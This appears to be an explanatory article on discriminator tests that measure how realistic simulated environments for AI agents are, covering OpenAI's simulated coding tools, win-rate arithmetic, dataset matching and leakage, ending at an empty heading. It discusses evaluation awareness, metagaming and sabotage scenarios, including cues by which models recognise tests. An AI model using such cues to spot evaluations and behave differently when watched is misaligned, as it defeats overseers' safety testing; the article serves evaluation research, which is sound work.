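# Discriminator tests of realism in simulated agent environments

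## What a discriminator test is and what it is used for

A discriminator test measures how closely a simulated environment for AI agents resembles the real one. The tester mixes records of agents working in the real environment with records of agents working in the simulation, then has a classifier or a language model label each record as real or simulated. If the labels are no more accurate than chance, the tester considers the simulation realistic.

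In this setting, an agent is a language model that calls tools (such as a terminal, a search engine or a booking system), reads what they return and decides what to do next. Its trajectory is the full record of one run, made up of the instructions, messages, tool calls and tool responses in order. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines the word similarly on its engineering blog and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A discriminator reads the trajectory, so it sees the agent's message and the tool's confirmation but not the database.

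Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent edits a file and then runs the project's tests with a terminal command. In the real environment, a computer executes the command and prints the results, such as 41 passes and one failure. In a simulated environment, a second language model, the tool simulator, receives the command and writes text that looks like test output without running any tests. In both cases, the agent receives text and continues from it.

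*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) gives a customer service example in which an agent looks up a customer's profile. The simulator has the company's policy, the conversation so far and one sample trajectory, but it has no customer database, and the sample contains no such lookup. It reasons that it will have to construct a sensible answer, then returns a neatly formatted record with an email address, a street in New York, a date of birth and a credit card.

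### Why developers simulate, and for what

The most pressing reason to simulate an agent's environment is that the agent could do harm in a live one. In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could leak sensitive information or make damaging changes during the evaluation, which are the harms the evaluation is meant to predict. Building a safe copy of everything the agent might access is also often impractical, because one trajectory can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation.

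Even harmless real tools cause practical problems. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists access keys, usage quotas, rate limits and interfaces that change or disappear, all of which make it hard to run an experiment at scale or repeat it later. Simulation is also quick. Engineers at Nubank, a digital bank, screen customer-service agents against simulated tools before any customer meets them, and *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports batches of 100 trajectories in under ten minutes. The paper acknowledges that this screening does not test the bank's back-end behaviour, delays, stored data or side effects.

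Developers put simulated environments to three main uses, and each one needs realism for a different reason.

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how often it will deceive users or produce forbidden content. Williams and colleagues forecast this by taking conversations that users had with an earlier model, keeping the opening part (the prefix) fixed, letting the new model write the next response, and counting the bad responses. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for chat traffic, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. When the model uses tools, the tools' responses also affect the count. Unexpected tool failures often provoke misbehaviour, according to Williams and colleagues, so a simulator whose tools always work would probably give a forecast that is too low.

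**Keeping a model from recognising a test.** A model that knows it is being tested may behave better. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and current models have a lot of it. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label trajectories as real use or evaluation, it labelled at least 98.9% of the trajectories in every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Anthropic therefore argues on its alignment blog that a test has to resemble deployment as closely as possible and give no cue that it is a test.

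Game theory has a strict version of the same requirement. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) models an agent that is deployed only if it acted as intended in simulation. The model puts simulated and real decisions in one "information set", meaning that the agent cannot tell which it faces and so must follow the same policy in both. If the agent could tell them apart, it could follow one policy until it passed and another afterwards.

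**Training agents.** A simulator can replace the real environment in which an agent practises. Li and colleagues trained small open models on trajectories that larger models had entirely made up, then let the small models practise in an environment where OpenAI's o4-mini wrote every tool response and decided whether the task had succeeded. On OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 42.6 after the first stage and 49.6 after the second. These scores measure the trained model's performance and are only indirect evidence of how realistic the simulator was.

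Castellani and colleagues generated about 6,000 tools that exist only as written specifications, and their simulator followed those specifications with 94% accuracy. A discriminator test cannot be run on these tools because there are no real trajectories to compare with the simulated ones.

### The test and its two forms

In the simplest discriminator test, the discriminator receives 500 real and 500 simulated trajectories, shuffled and unlabeled, and labels each one as real or simulated. Guessing gets about 500 right, so chance accuracy is 50%. A discriminator that gets 900 right has found some difference between the two sets, while one that gets 510 right has found almost none. In a common variant, the discriminator receives one real and one simulated trajectory at a time, in random order, and has to pick the real one. Chance accuracy is 50% in this version too.

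The discriminator comes in two forms. One is a trained classifier, which learns from labelled examples and then labels new ones. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026), a study of simulated social media, trains a classifier built on BERT, a small language model, with 200,000 real and simulated message threads and uses it as the only measure of realism. A classifier can also work from numbers instead of text. In *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) reduce each conversation to 19 numbers describing how the user behaved and give those to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

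The other form is a prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that is asked which transcripts are real without being trained for the task. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) used one on audits by Petri, an automated tool in which an "auditor" model invents a scenario, plays the user and writes the tool responses. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was shown each audit next to real coding sessions. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reused the prompt but used the model under test as the judge, which makes sense if the concern is what that model can recognise. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) follows the same pairwise method. Kantharuban and Mueller ran a prompted judge alongside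 their random forest, with four human and four simulated examples in the judge's prompt.

A discriminator test can use a trained classifier or a prompted judge, though people often describe it as if it always used a classifier. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues for a classifier trained on real and simulated responses and retrained whenever the simulator changes. But the best-known results of 2026, OpenAI's on simulated coding tools and those of Kissane and colleagues, come from prompted judges. A classifier trained on thousands of simulated trajectories can detect faint regularities that no single transcript reveals, such as timestamps that are slightly too even. A prompted judge has only its general knowledge, its instructions and the transcripts it is given, so OpenAI's figure doesn't show that the simulator would fool a trained classifier.

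A third option is to use human judges, mostly for testing simulated users. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and said which user was real. *TRACER* (2026) describes the same test with dialogues from 500 sessions.

### Accuracy, win rate and AUROC

These papers report their results in different units, and some of the units run in opposite directions. Discriminator accuracy is the share of trajectories, or of pairs, that the discriminator labels correctly. The win rate looks at the same pairs from the simulator's side: it is the share in which the discriminator takes the simulated trajectory for the real one. When the discriminator has to choose, every pair is either a correct answer or a win for the simulator, so

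win rate = 100% − pairwise accuracy.

Without any aids, OpenAI's simulator had a win rate of 11.6%, which is equivalent to a pairwise accuracy of 88.4%. The table shows this conversion and those for several other published results.

| Source and case | Figure as published | Win rate | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, tool simulator without aids | win rate 11.6% | 11.6% | 88.4% |
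| Williams and colleagues, tool simulator with all aids | win rate 49.5% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Kissane and colleagues, standard audits | win rate 4.6% | 4.6% | 95.4% |
| Kissane and colleagues, audits with real code and prompts | win rate 32.8% | 32.8% | 67.2% |
| *SWE-Together*, simulated users | "Turing pass rate" 46% | 46% | 54% |
| *TRACER*, best simulated users | identification accuracy 49.5% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
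| Kantharuban and Mueller, GPT 5.4 Mini without a persona | distance from chance 0.44 | 6% (or 94%) | 94% (or 6%) |

OpenAI and *TRACER* both report a figure of 49.5%, but OpenAI's is the simulator's win rate and *TRACER*'s is the annotators' accuracy. Confusing the two measures does no harm here because both values are so close to 50%. But if a win rate of 11.6% were misread as accuracy, a simulator that the judge nearly always catches would seem to be one that nearly always fools it.

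The last row is also easy to misread. Kantharuban and Mueller report how far the win rate lies from 0.5, ignoring the sign and counting a tie as half a win. Their 0.44 could therefore describe a simulator that almost never passes for human or one that almost always does. They describe this simulator as nearly always distinguishable. Dropping the sign makes some sense, because a win rate far from 50% in either direction shows that the judge can tell simulated and real trajectories apart. A judge that picks the simulated trajectory as the real one 94% of the time separates the two very well but swaps the labels. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* makes this point against an earlier claim that language models pass the Turing test because judges find them more humanlike than people.

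AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies to discriminators that score each trajectory on how likely it is to be simulated. It is the probability that a randomly chosen simulated trajectory scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If the tester pairs real and simulated trajectories at random and labels the higher-scoring one simulated, pairwise accuracy equals AUROC, so 88.4% corresponds to 0.884. The match is only approximate for a judge that reads both transcripts side by side, because the comparison can reveal differences that neither transcript shows alone.

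Accuracy on single trajectories does not convert as directly to AUROC, because it also depends on the discriminator's threshold. For example, a classifier that scores every real trajectory between 0.6 and 0.7 and every simulated one between 0.8 and 0.9 has an AUROC of 1, but its accuracy is 50% if it calls everything above 0.5 simulated.

Even with the best threshold, a discriminator is less accurate on single trajectories than on pairs. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with centres *d* standard deviations apart, pairwise accuracy is Φ(*d*/√2) and the best accuracy on single trajectories is Φ(*d*/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A pairwise accuracy of 88.4% gives *d* ≈ 1.69, which implies about 80% on single trajectories. The same discriminator can therefore score 88% or 80% on the same simulator, depending on whether the tester presents pairs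 or single trajectories.

### Where the test comes from

One of the two origins of the discriminator test is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether people can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) applies the idea to whole simulated Reddit discussions, with a human observer. It gives Turing's threshold as fooling people more than 30% of the time.

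Discriminator tests also have roots in statistics, where a two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) traces the idea of using a classifier for this to work by Jerome Friedman in 2003. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can beat chance at telling new examples apart. Generative adversarial networks, which appeared in 2014, use the same idea in training, with one network producing samples while another tries to tell them from real data.

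*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) combined the two lines of work by replacing Turing's human judge with a trained classifier. The classifier's accuracy on social-media replies was at least 85% for every model tested.

Both ancestors of the discriminator test are used to test whether a given judge can tell two things apart. Developers want to know whether they can rely on what happens in a simulation, and a judge's failure to tell it from the real thing does not necessarily show that they can. Kantharuban and Mueller ranked several user simulators by how human they seemed and again by how well they reproduced agents' successes and failures with real users, and the two rankings differed. Whether passing a discriminator test justifies trust also depends on what the simulation is used for. A forecast needs the right rate of misbehaviour,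 which a simulator could get wrong even if every transcript looks ordinary. Hiding a test from a model requires that there be no cue this particular model can notice. Training might work even in an obviously fake simulation, as long as the skills carry over.

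## One test from start to finish: OpenAI's simulated tools for coding agents

The 49.5% win rate for OpenAI's tool simulator comes from a test that Williams and colleagues ran on OpenAI employees' sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Most of their paper concerns ChatGPT conversations, but they also wanted to assess the risks of a new model inside the company. They regarded agentic coding as a stress test because so much of what a coding agent does depends on files and services outside the conversation.

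### From a recorded session to a pair

The researchers started with roughly 120,000 Codex trajectories, sampled uniformly from the traffic for which OpenAI had the full state of the code. The test therefore excluded sessions without that state, which are presumably harder to simulate.

GPT-5.4 was the agent in the recorded sessions. To simulate a session, the researchers cut the recording off after a user's message and had GPT-5.5, the model whose internal release they wanted to preview, continue from there. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, the tool simulator, another copy of GPT-5.4, wrote the response.

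Suppose an engineer has spent an hour with the agent on a nightly data job that keeps failing, and now asks whether last night's run failed for the same reason. In the recording, GPT-5.4 fetched the job's log from an internal service, opened two files, ran a test and reported back. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 starts with the same history and question. It may fetch a longer stretch of the log or skip the test, and the simulator has to respond to whatever it tries.

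Each session then had two versions of its final turn, one real and one simulated. The discriminator, a prompted GPT-5.4, read the shared prefix and the two versions, shown in random order, and had to pick the real one. It could also have chosen based on differences in style between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which are unrelated to the tools.

Because both versions share a prefix, the discriminator cannot tell them apart by differences in what real and simulated users ask about. The shared prefix also makes the test easier to pass, since the simulator has to stay realistic for only one turn. A turn can include many tool calls, but the test would miss contradictions that build up over a long series of requests.

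### What the simulator had to work with

Without additional information, the simulator had to make up the contents of files and logs it had not been given, and the discriminator correctly identified the simulation in almost nine out of ten pairs. Williams and colleagues then gave the simulator four sources of information.

The most direct of these aids was the recording itself. If GPT-5.5 made a call that GPT-5.4 had also made, the simulator could return the recorded response word for word. If the call was only similar, the simulator could adapt the recorded response. For example, if the recording contained the last 100 lines of the log and GPT-5.5 requested 200, the simulator could copy those 100 lines and invent the rest in the same pattern. It could also reproduce failures from the original session, such as a log service timing out, which are a common trigger of misbehaviour. The recording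 became less useful as GPT-5.5's actions diverged from GPT-5.4's.

The simulator also had the codebase in a container, an isolated environment where programs can run without affecting anything outside it. The code was as it had been at the time of the session, including files the engineer had not yet put under version control. If a command needed no network or outside state, the simulator could run it and return the output. File contents, line numbers and test failures are then correct, and they stay consistent when the agent edits a file and reads it again, which is hard for a model inventing the file as it goes.

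Many responses depend on things outside the codebase, so the simulator could search a database of tool calls and responses from other conversations to find what a particular tool's output typically looks like. In the example, the database might show how the log service formats its timestamps and error codes, but not what went wrong last night.

The last aid is read-only access to network services and connectors (links to other applications). With it, the simulator could look up what a request would probably have returned, without letting the model under test change anything. The answer could still be wrong if the service has changed since the session took place, and the simulator would still have to invent a confirmation for a request that would have altered something, such as posting a message.

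These aids affect what the test measures. With the container, some of the "simulated" output is real. With the recording, the simulator has access to the real half of the pair while it helps produce the other half. This is reasonable for OpenAI, which always has the recording when it replays its own traffic. But a developer simulating tools for tasks that no agent has yet attempted has no recording, and should not expect OpenAI's win rate.

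### The result and the tuning behind it

With all four aids, the win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%. At that point the discriminator did barely better than tossing a coin.

Williams and colleagues also ran an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. Every aid they tested appeared to raise the win rate on its own, and combining them appeared to raise it further. But the aids overlap. For example, the recording and the read-only services might both supply the same log, so the benefit of adding one aid depends on which others the simulator already has.

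The win rate also reflects eight iterations of tuning, in which AI agents alternated between rewriting the simulator's prompt to raise its win rate and rewriting the discriminator's prompt to make it harder to fool. If they had improved only the simulator, it might have learned to fool that one discriminator while remaining obvious to others. Improving the discriminator too makes this less likely, though both were GPT-5.4 and may have shared blind spots.

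Some press accounts misattributed this win rate to the discriminator. They include AlgeriaTech, which describes 11.6% as "near-random guessing", and The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). Their reading reverses the result, because the discriminator got worse as the simulator improved. OpenAI's announcement may have contributed to the confusion, because it gives the two win rates without specifying whose they are. The paper defines the win rate in a figure caption.

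### Does it look like a test?

The paper's second measure of realism is how often a model classifies a trajectory as an evaluation. The published rates are for ChatGPT conversations and exclude Codex traffic, so they don't directly measure realism for the coding agents.

GPT-5.2 produced all the trajectories for this comparison, which came from real conversations with users, simulations in which it answered the same kind of traffic again, and traditional evaluations. In separate calls, GPT-5.2 also acted as the detector, reading each full trajectory and classifying it as production traffic or an evaluation.

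| Trajectories | Approximate number | Labelled as evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Real chat | 300,000 | 5.38% |
| Simulated chat | 224,000 | 5.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | 1,000 | 100% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 3,000 | 100% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 360 | 98.89% |
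| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 809 | 99.51% |

The detector flagged simulated chat as a test about as rarely as it flagged real chat. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms on real traffic came largely from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

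Those cues explain a good part of the match. They are in the user's request, which is real even in a simulated conversation. Only the last reply is new, so little in the simulation could make it look like an exam.

Unlike the discriminator, the detector judged whether a conversation looked like a test, and a badly simulated conversation might not look like one. Treating its verdict of "evaluation" as "simulated" would give 49.9% accuracy on equal numbers of real and simulated chats, about what guessing would achieve. A discriminator designed to distinguish the two might still find differences.

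Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote while producing the replies. The model explicitly considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. It reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen, which the paper calls metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones. These rates describe the model being tested, whose behaviour could change if it suspected a test. They are reassuring for chat, to the extent that the model writes down what it suspects.

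The researchers say they used the same detection method for the coding agents, but they report no rate. A coding agent sees many simulated tool responses before it finishes a turn, and any of them could arouse suspicion, so the 5.12% cannot be used as the rate for coding agents.

### What the paper leaves open

Williams and colleagues leave out several details needed to judge the 49.5%. The most basic is how many pairs the discriminator judged. OpenAI had 120,000 trajectories, but they do not say how many were used, and they give no confidence interval. By comparison, *SWE-Together* reports 312 human judgments on 156 pairs and a win rate of 46%, with a 95% interval of 40.5% to 51.6%.

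The number of independent judgments matters even for a result this close to 50%. With 312, the interval around 49.5% would run from about 44% to 55%, so the discriminator might have had a modest but useful ability to spot simulations. With 10,000, it would run from 48.5% to 50.5%. With all 120,000, it would run from about 49.2% to 49.8%, which excludes 50% and would mean the discriminator had a real but tiny advantage.

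The paper also leaves unclear whether the final score came from trajectories that were not used in the tuning. If the agents revised the prompts on the same sessions that produced the 49.5%, the prompts may fit peculiarities of those sessions, and the win rate on new ones could be different. The reported rate would tend to be too high if the agents revised the simulator's prompt last and too low if they revised the discriminator's last, but the paper does not give the order.

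There is also no breakdown by type of task. When an agent only edits and tests local code, the container can supply most of the responses by running the commands, but the language model has to supply much more when the agent consults dashboards, files tickets and sends messages. A single average could hide a large difference between these two kinds of session. If the discriminator guessed on 99% of pairs and caught every simulation in the remaining 1%, the win rate would be exactly 49.5%. If that 1% consisted of sessions with outages or refused permissions, the simulator would be failing in the situations where misbehaviour is most likely.

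Anyone who wants to repeat the test would also need the discriminator's prompt, which the paper does not include. Ahlqvist and colleagues later had a judge decide which of two transcripts of the same task came from a real environment, and they did publish prompt text for their realism experiments.

### Earlier and later runs

OpenAI has reported the same kind of comparison in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The GPT-5.5 system card, published in April 2026, before the paper, describes a simulator that had only the codebase and the original trajectory. GPT-5.4 was the judge there too, and it picked the original trajectory over the simulated one 52.5% of the time.

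That earlier result suggests that the recording and the codebase account for most of the improvement, and that the database and the network access add little to the average. But the discriminator's prompt may have been weaker in April than in June. If so, the simulator's output was harder to detect in April, and the two runs cannot be compared directly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports the test again. The simulator had all four aids, and the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three new models. The simulated trajectory won 42% of the time.

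| Run | Aids | Discriminator | Win rate | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 system card, April 2026 | codebase, original trajectory | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, June 2026 | all four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.6 system card, July 2026 | all four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 58% |

The 52.5% in the April card is the real trajectory's win rate, while the 42% in the July card is the simulated trajectory's, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

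A discriminator that is right 58% of the time has detected a difference between simulated and real sessions, provided it judged enough pairs, but neither card includes the number of pairs. A win rate of 42% would be compatible with guessing over 100 pairs but not over 1,000. A stronger judge is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the policy and the recorded sessions had also changed, and it is unclear from the July card whether anyone retuned the prompts. Running the old GPT-5.4 discriminator on the July pairs would have helped to separate these causes. Until someone does that, the 49.5% is best read as one simulator's result against one prompted judge in one set of sessions.

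OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Comparing two models requires less realism from the simulator than estimating an absolute rate, because unrealistic tools may distort both models' behaviour to a similar degree. This reasoning fails if one model is better at noticing that the tools are simulated.

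## Collecting trajectories that can be compared

OpenAI's real and simulated trajectories came from different models, so its discriminator could have distinguished them by model instead of by tools. This problem comes from how the tester collects the two datasets, so a better discriminator will not fix it.

### Deciding what may differ

To test the environment alone, researchers should keep everything else the same: the tasks, users, policy, harness and session length. The harness is the program that connects a model to its tools, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It supplies the system prompt, tool definitions and occasional reminders, so a mismatch can reveal a simulation before the agent has called a tool. The win rate in coding audits rose from 9% to 21% when Ahlqvist and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside the real Claude Code instead of letting the auditor make up a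 system prompt and tools.

The policy is harder to match, because developers usually want to test a model that has no real sessions yet. There are four possible datasets:

| | Real environment | Simulated environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy** | A: recorded sessions | B: the old model again, with simulated tools |
| **New policy** | C: available only once the new model is in use | D: the new model, with simulated tools |

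Comparing A with B isolates the effect of the environment. Comparing C with D does too, but is possible only after release. Comparing A with D, as OpenAI did to get its 49.5% figure, changes both the model and the environment.

Williams and colleagues made the A–B comparison for rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded prefixes again and compared the results with what it had done in production. Any gap had to come from the simulated environment, since the model and the prefixes were the same. The environment accounted for most of the largest forecasting errors. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and with a perfect environment the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also had GPT-5.4 redo internal Codex sessions, which gave them the material for an A–B discriminator test, but the win rate they published is for GPT-5.5.

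A tester who has only A and D can estimate how much the policy matters by comparing trajectories from two older models that have both worked with real tools. If the discriminator tells those two models apart in 65% of pairs, then a score of 67% on A against D is only weak evidence that something is wrong with the simulated tools.

### How a change of model affects the score

Changing the model can make a simulator look worse by giving the discriminator an extra clue, but it can also make the simulator look better, because judges find some models' work more lifelike than others'.

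Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EvalDetectBench*, using coding sessions from real use of six models. Each model then judged about 50 sessions from each of the six, including itself, as evaluation or deployment. Every judge rated the sessions of Claude Opus 4.5 as the least like an evaluation, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. Although all the sessions were real, which model produced them explained 11.25% of the variance in the ratings. If a judge with this preference compared a recording of a GPT model with a simulated session in which Opus 4.5 was the agent, the agent's style would count in the simulation's favour and might make up for some badly invented tool responses.

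People may also bring different work to different models, which could produce the same pattern. To check, the researchers cut each conversation down to the user's first message and one reply. With the original reply, the model's identity explained 2.8% of the variance. When the judge wrote its own reply, this fell to 1.0%, and the requests from Opus users looked the most like evaluations. Style was therefore the main cause. For Opus, the tasks made conversations look more like evaluations, but its style had the opposite effect and outweighed them.

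Rewriting the end of a conversation doesn't remove the original model's effect. After each judge replaced the last nine messages with its own, the original model still explained 9.86% of the variance. This is a problem for tests that compare unrelated real and simulated sessions, though not for OpenAI's, where both versions share a prefix.

For these reasons, *EvalDetectBench* has each model under test run the agentic tasks afresh instead of using a fixed archive of agent evaluations, so the trajectories show that model's own behaviour and style. Generating the transcripts is cheap compared with judging them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues estimate that it costs $237 of the roughly $4,400 needed to replicate the main experiments at list prices.

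The real half of the data is harder to refresh, because an unreleased model has no users. The researchers recommend using real sessions from the same model family. Where there are none, they shift the scores of each group of real transcripts a tenth of the way towards the range that the judge gives to sessions from its own model family. They call this a pragmatic correction with no known error bounds.

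### Cues from the task and cues from the environment

A discriminator can succeed because the tasks differ, even when the same policy produced both sets of trajectories. For example, safety evaluators often want to know what an agent would do if it had a chance to sabotage research, which ordinary users rarely give it. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separate these task cues from environment cues in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Environment cues come from the simulated user's behaviour and the tool responses.

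The researchers reconstructed sessions of the institute's own Claude Code use from logged requests to the model, and a language model summarised each session as a task. The model under test then worked through each task in an imitation of Claude Code built on Petri, with Sonnet 4.5 playing the user and writing the tool responses. The tasks were therefore real, though the environment was simulated. The researchers ran their sabotage scenarios in the same set-up, then showed models pairs of trajectories and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation.

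| Pair | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real session and a staff task in the simulation | mainly the environment | near chance; the best judge was right 62% of the time |
| Real session and a sabotage scenario in the simulation | task and environment | every judge found the sabotage scenario more test-like |
| Sabotage scenario in the new set-up and in standard Petri | the simulated environment | Sonnet 4.5 found the new set-up less test-like 74% of the time |

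In the sabotage pairs, the judges often explained their choice by citing the high stakes and the sensitive situation. Better simulated tools would not remove that cue. Souly and colleagues argue that it need not invalidate an evaluation, since a model that met the same task in deployment would be just as suspicious. The argument depends on the same tasks occurring in deployment. As they acknowledge, models probably do not yet do much of such work, so there is little real behaviour to check the argument against.

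The near-chance result for ordinary tasks also needs some care because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. When Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, the same model had produced both sets, so the comparison was clean. Opus 4.5 Preview, which scored 62%, was comparing its own simulated sessions with another model's real ones, and some of its advantage may have come from differences in style.

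Most of the judges did worse than chance, mistaking the real session for the evaluation more often than not. The institute's line of work might be one reason. One of its researchers, for example, used Claude Code on a project to edit transcripts so that models would believe they were in deployment. If the real sessions include a lot of this kind of work, they could look like tests themselves, and a simulation would seem more realistic beside them than beside a web developer's sessions.

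Summarising a session also discards details of the original request, such as its wording and whatever the user left unexplained. Ahlqvist and colleagues kept more of the task fixed by starting each simulation with the user's actual first message from one of 50 real Claude Code sessions. A judge model then compared the simulation with the original session. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each identified the real session in more than 80% of pairs, even when the simulations used the best single method, so the institute's near-chance result probably doesn't extend to newer models.

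A difference in the mix of tasks can affect a score even if no single task looks odd. In *EvalDetectBench*, 98 of the 413 evaluation trajectories and 145 of the 333 deployment trajectories are agentic, and the rest are chats. A rule that calls every chat an evaluation and every agentic session deployment would be right for 460 of the 746, or 62%, with an AUROC of 0.60. The judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89, so the mix can't account for everything they detected. But a tester who wants to attribute a score to the environment should balance the session types or score each type separately.

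### Where real trajectories come from

A developer's private logs are the closest match to the inputs its models will receive, but they also cover only some conversations. For OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow their data to be used for improving models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, Enterprise customers and other companies' software. Testing a simulator on this data therefore doesn't show how well it simulates users who upload files.

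Outside researchers can use public chat data. The best-known collection, WildChat, gathered conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their chats. Forecasts based on WildChat missed the true rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. WildChat's age also causes a problem in a discriminator test, because the real conversations were written with older models than the simulated ones.

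People can publish their own coding-agent session histories with a tool called DataClaw. *EvalDetectBench* took 115 of its 333 deployment trajectories from this source, covering 29 models and five harnesses. This variety is useful, but the sample includes only people willing to publish their work, and many of the records don't identify the harness, so the researchers had to infer it.

Researchers can also record themselves and their colleagues, which makes consent and complete logs easier to obtain. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared audits with 20 WildChat conversations that Kissane and colleagues had also used, and with 20 Claude Code sessions from fellows of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a research and training organisation. The fellows donated the sessions for internal use only, so nobody outside the project can repeat that part of the test.

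A reference set this narrow makes the score depend on a handful of sessions. If every audit is paired with all 20 references, each reference accounts for 5% of the pairs. If one reference were so strange that judges always preferred the audit, and the audits lost to the other 19, the win rate would be 5%. That is more than the 2% that standard audits achieved with Opus 4.8 as the judge. Running more audits would make the estimate more precise, but the wins would still all come from one strange reference. Breaking the win rate down by reference transcript would show whether a few references accounted for the wins.

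A narrow set of real sessions also lets the discriminator use topic as a clue. If all the real sessions concern machine-learning research, it can reject a simulated session about hotel bookings without reading the tool responses. And if the simulator's developers have only those sessions, they may build a simulator that is good at research code but untested on everything else.

### Leakage

Even well-matched sessions can differ in how they were recorded, stored or cleaned. Such a difference is called leakage when it lets the discriminator tell real sessions from simulated ones without judging the environment. For example, real logs may give times to the millisecond and simulated ones to the second. One dataset may have a field for exit codes that the other lacks. A database may cut long tool responses at 10,000 characters, or a privacy filter may replace real names with placeholders but leave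 the simulator's invented names in place.

Length is an especially common problem. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor many more turns, and the audits they selected from those runs were three to five times as long as the standard ones. Those audits did poorly on realism against some models, and the researchers suggest that length could be the reason. If so, we can't tell from the win rate whether the content of the longer audits was less realistic.

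The most explicit procedure for catching leakage comes from research on search engines. *SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) presents a toolkit for testing simulated users who type queries, look at results and click on them. The toolkit uses a classifier to separate real sessions from simulated ones and reports its AUROC alongside four baselines. The simulators reuse the result pages from real sessions and mainly generate new clicks, so the classifier can't use the pages to tell the sessions apart.

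| Baseline | What the tester does | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | trains a classifier only on which fields are present | a high score means that the records differ in format |
| Structure only | trains it only on the types of action and their order | a high score means that the sequence of actions differs |
| Length masked | removes the features that measure session length | a large drop means that length did much of the work |
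| Shuffled labels | assigns "real" and "simulated" at random | a score above chance points to an error in the procedure or too little data |

The toolkit reports the main score only if the metadata-only and shuffled-label baselines both have an AUROC below 0.55. In Zerhoudi's runs, the metadata-only baseline reached at most 0.50 and the shuffled-label baseline at most 0.55, which is at the limit, while the main scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.919.

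The other two baselines help explain a score and have no cut-off. If the main score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 without the length features, the tester still has to find out why the lengths differ. The agent might finish sooner because the simulated tools fail less often, which is a real difference between the environments. Or the tester might have stopped every simulated session after 30 turns.

A fixed limit of 0.55 suits large datasets better than small ones. With 100 real and 100 simulated trajectories, the AUROC of a discriminator performing at chance has a standard error of about 0.041, so it would exceed 0.55 about one time in nine. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013 and the AUROC would almost never exceed the limit. Someone with a small dataset can shuffle the labels many times and compare the main score with the distribution of the resulting scores.

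*SIMEVAL-IR* also requires what Zerhoudi calls loss accounting. Each dataset conversion produces a file that lists how many sessions went in, which fields it dropped and how often values were missing. When the toolkit imported a large log of AOL searches, it discarded 14,311 single-query traces because they fell below the minimum length. If a tester applied that filter to the real sessions but not to the simulated ones, any session with one query would certainly be simulated.

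### An example of leakage

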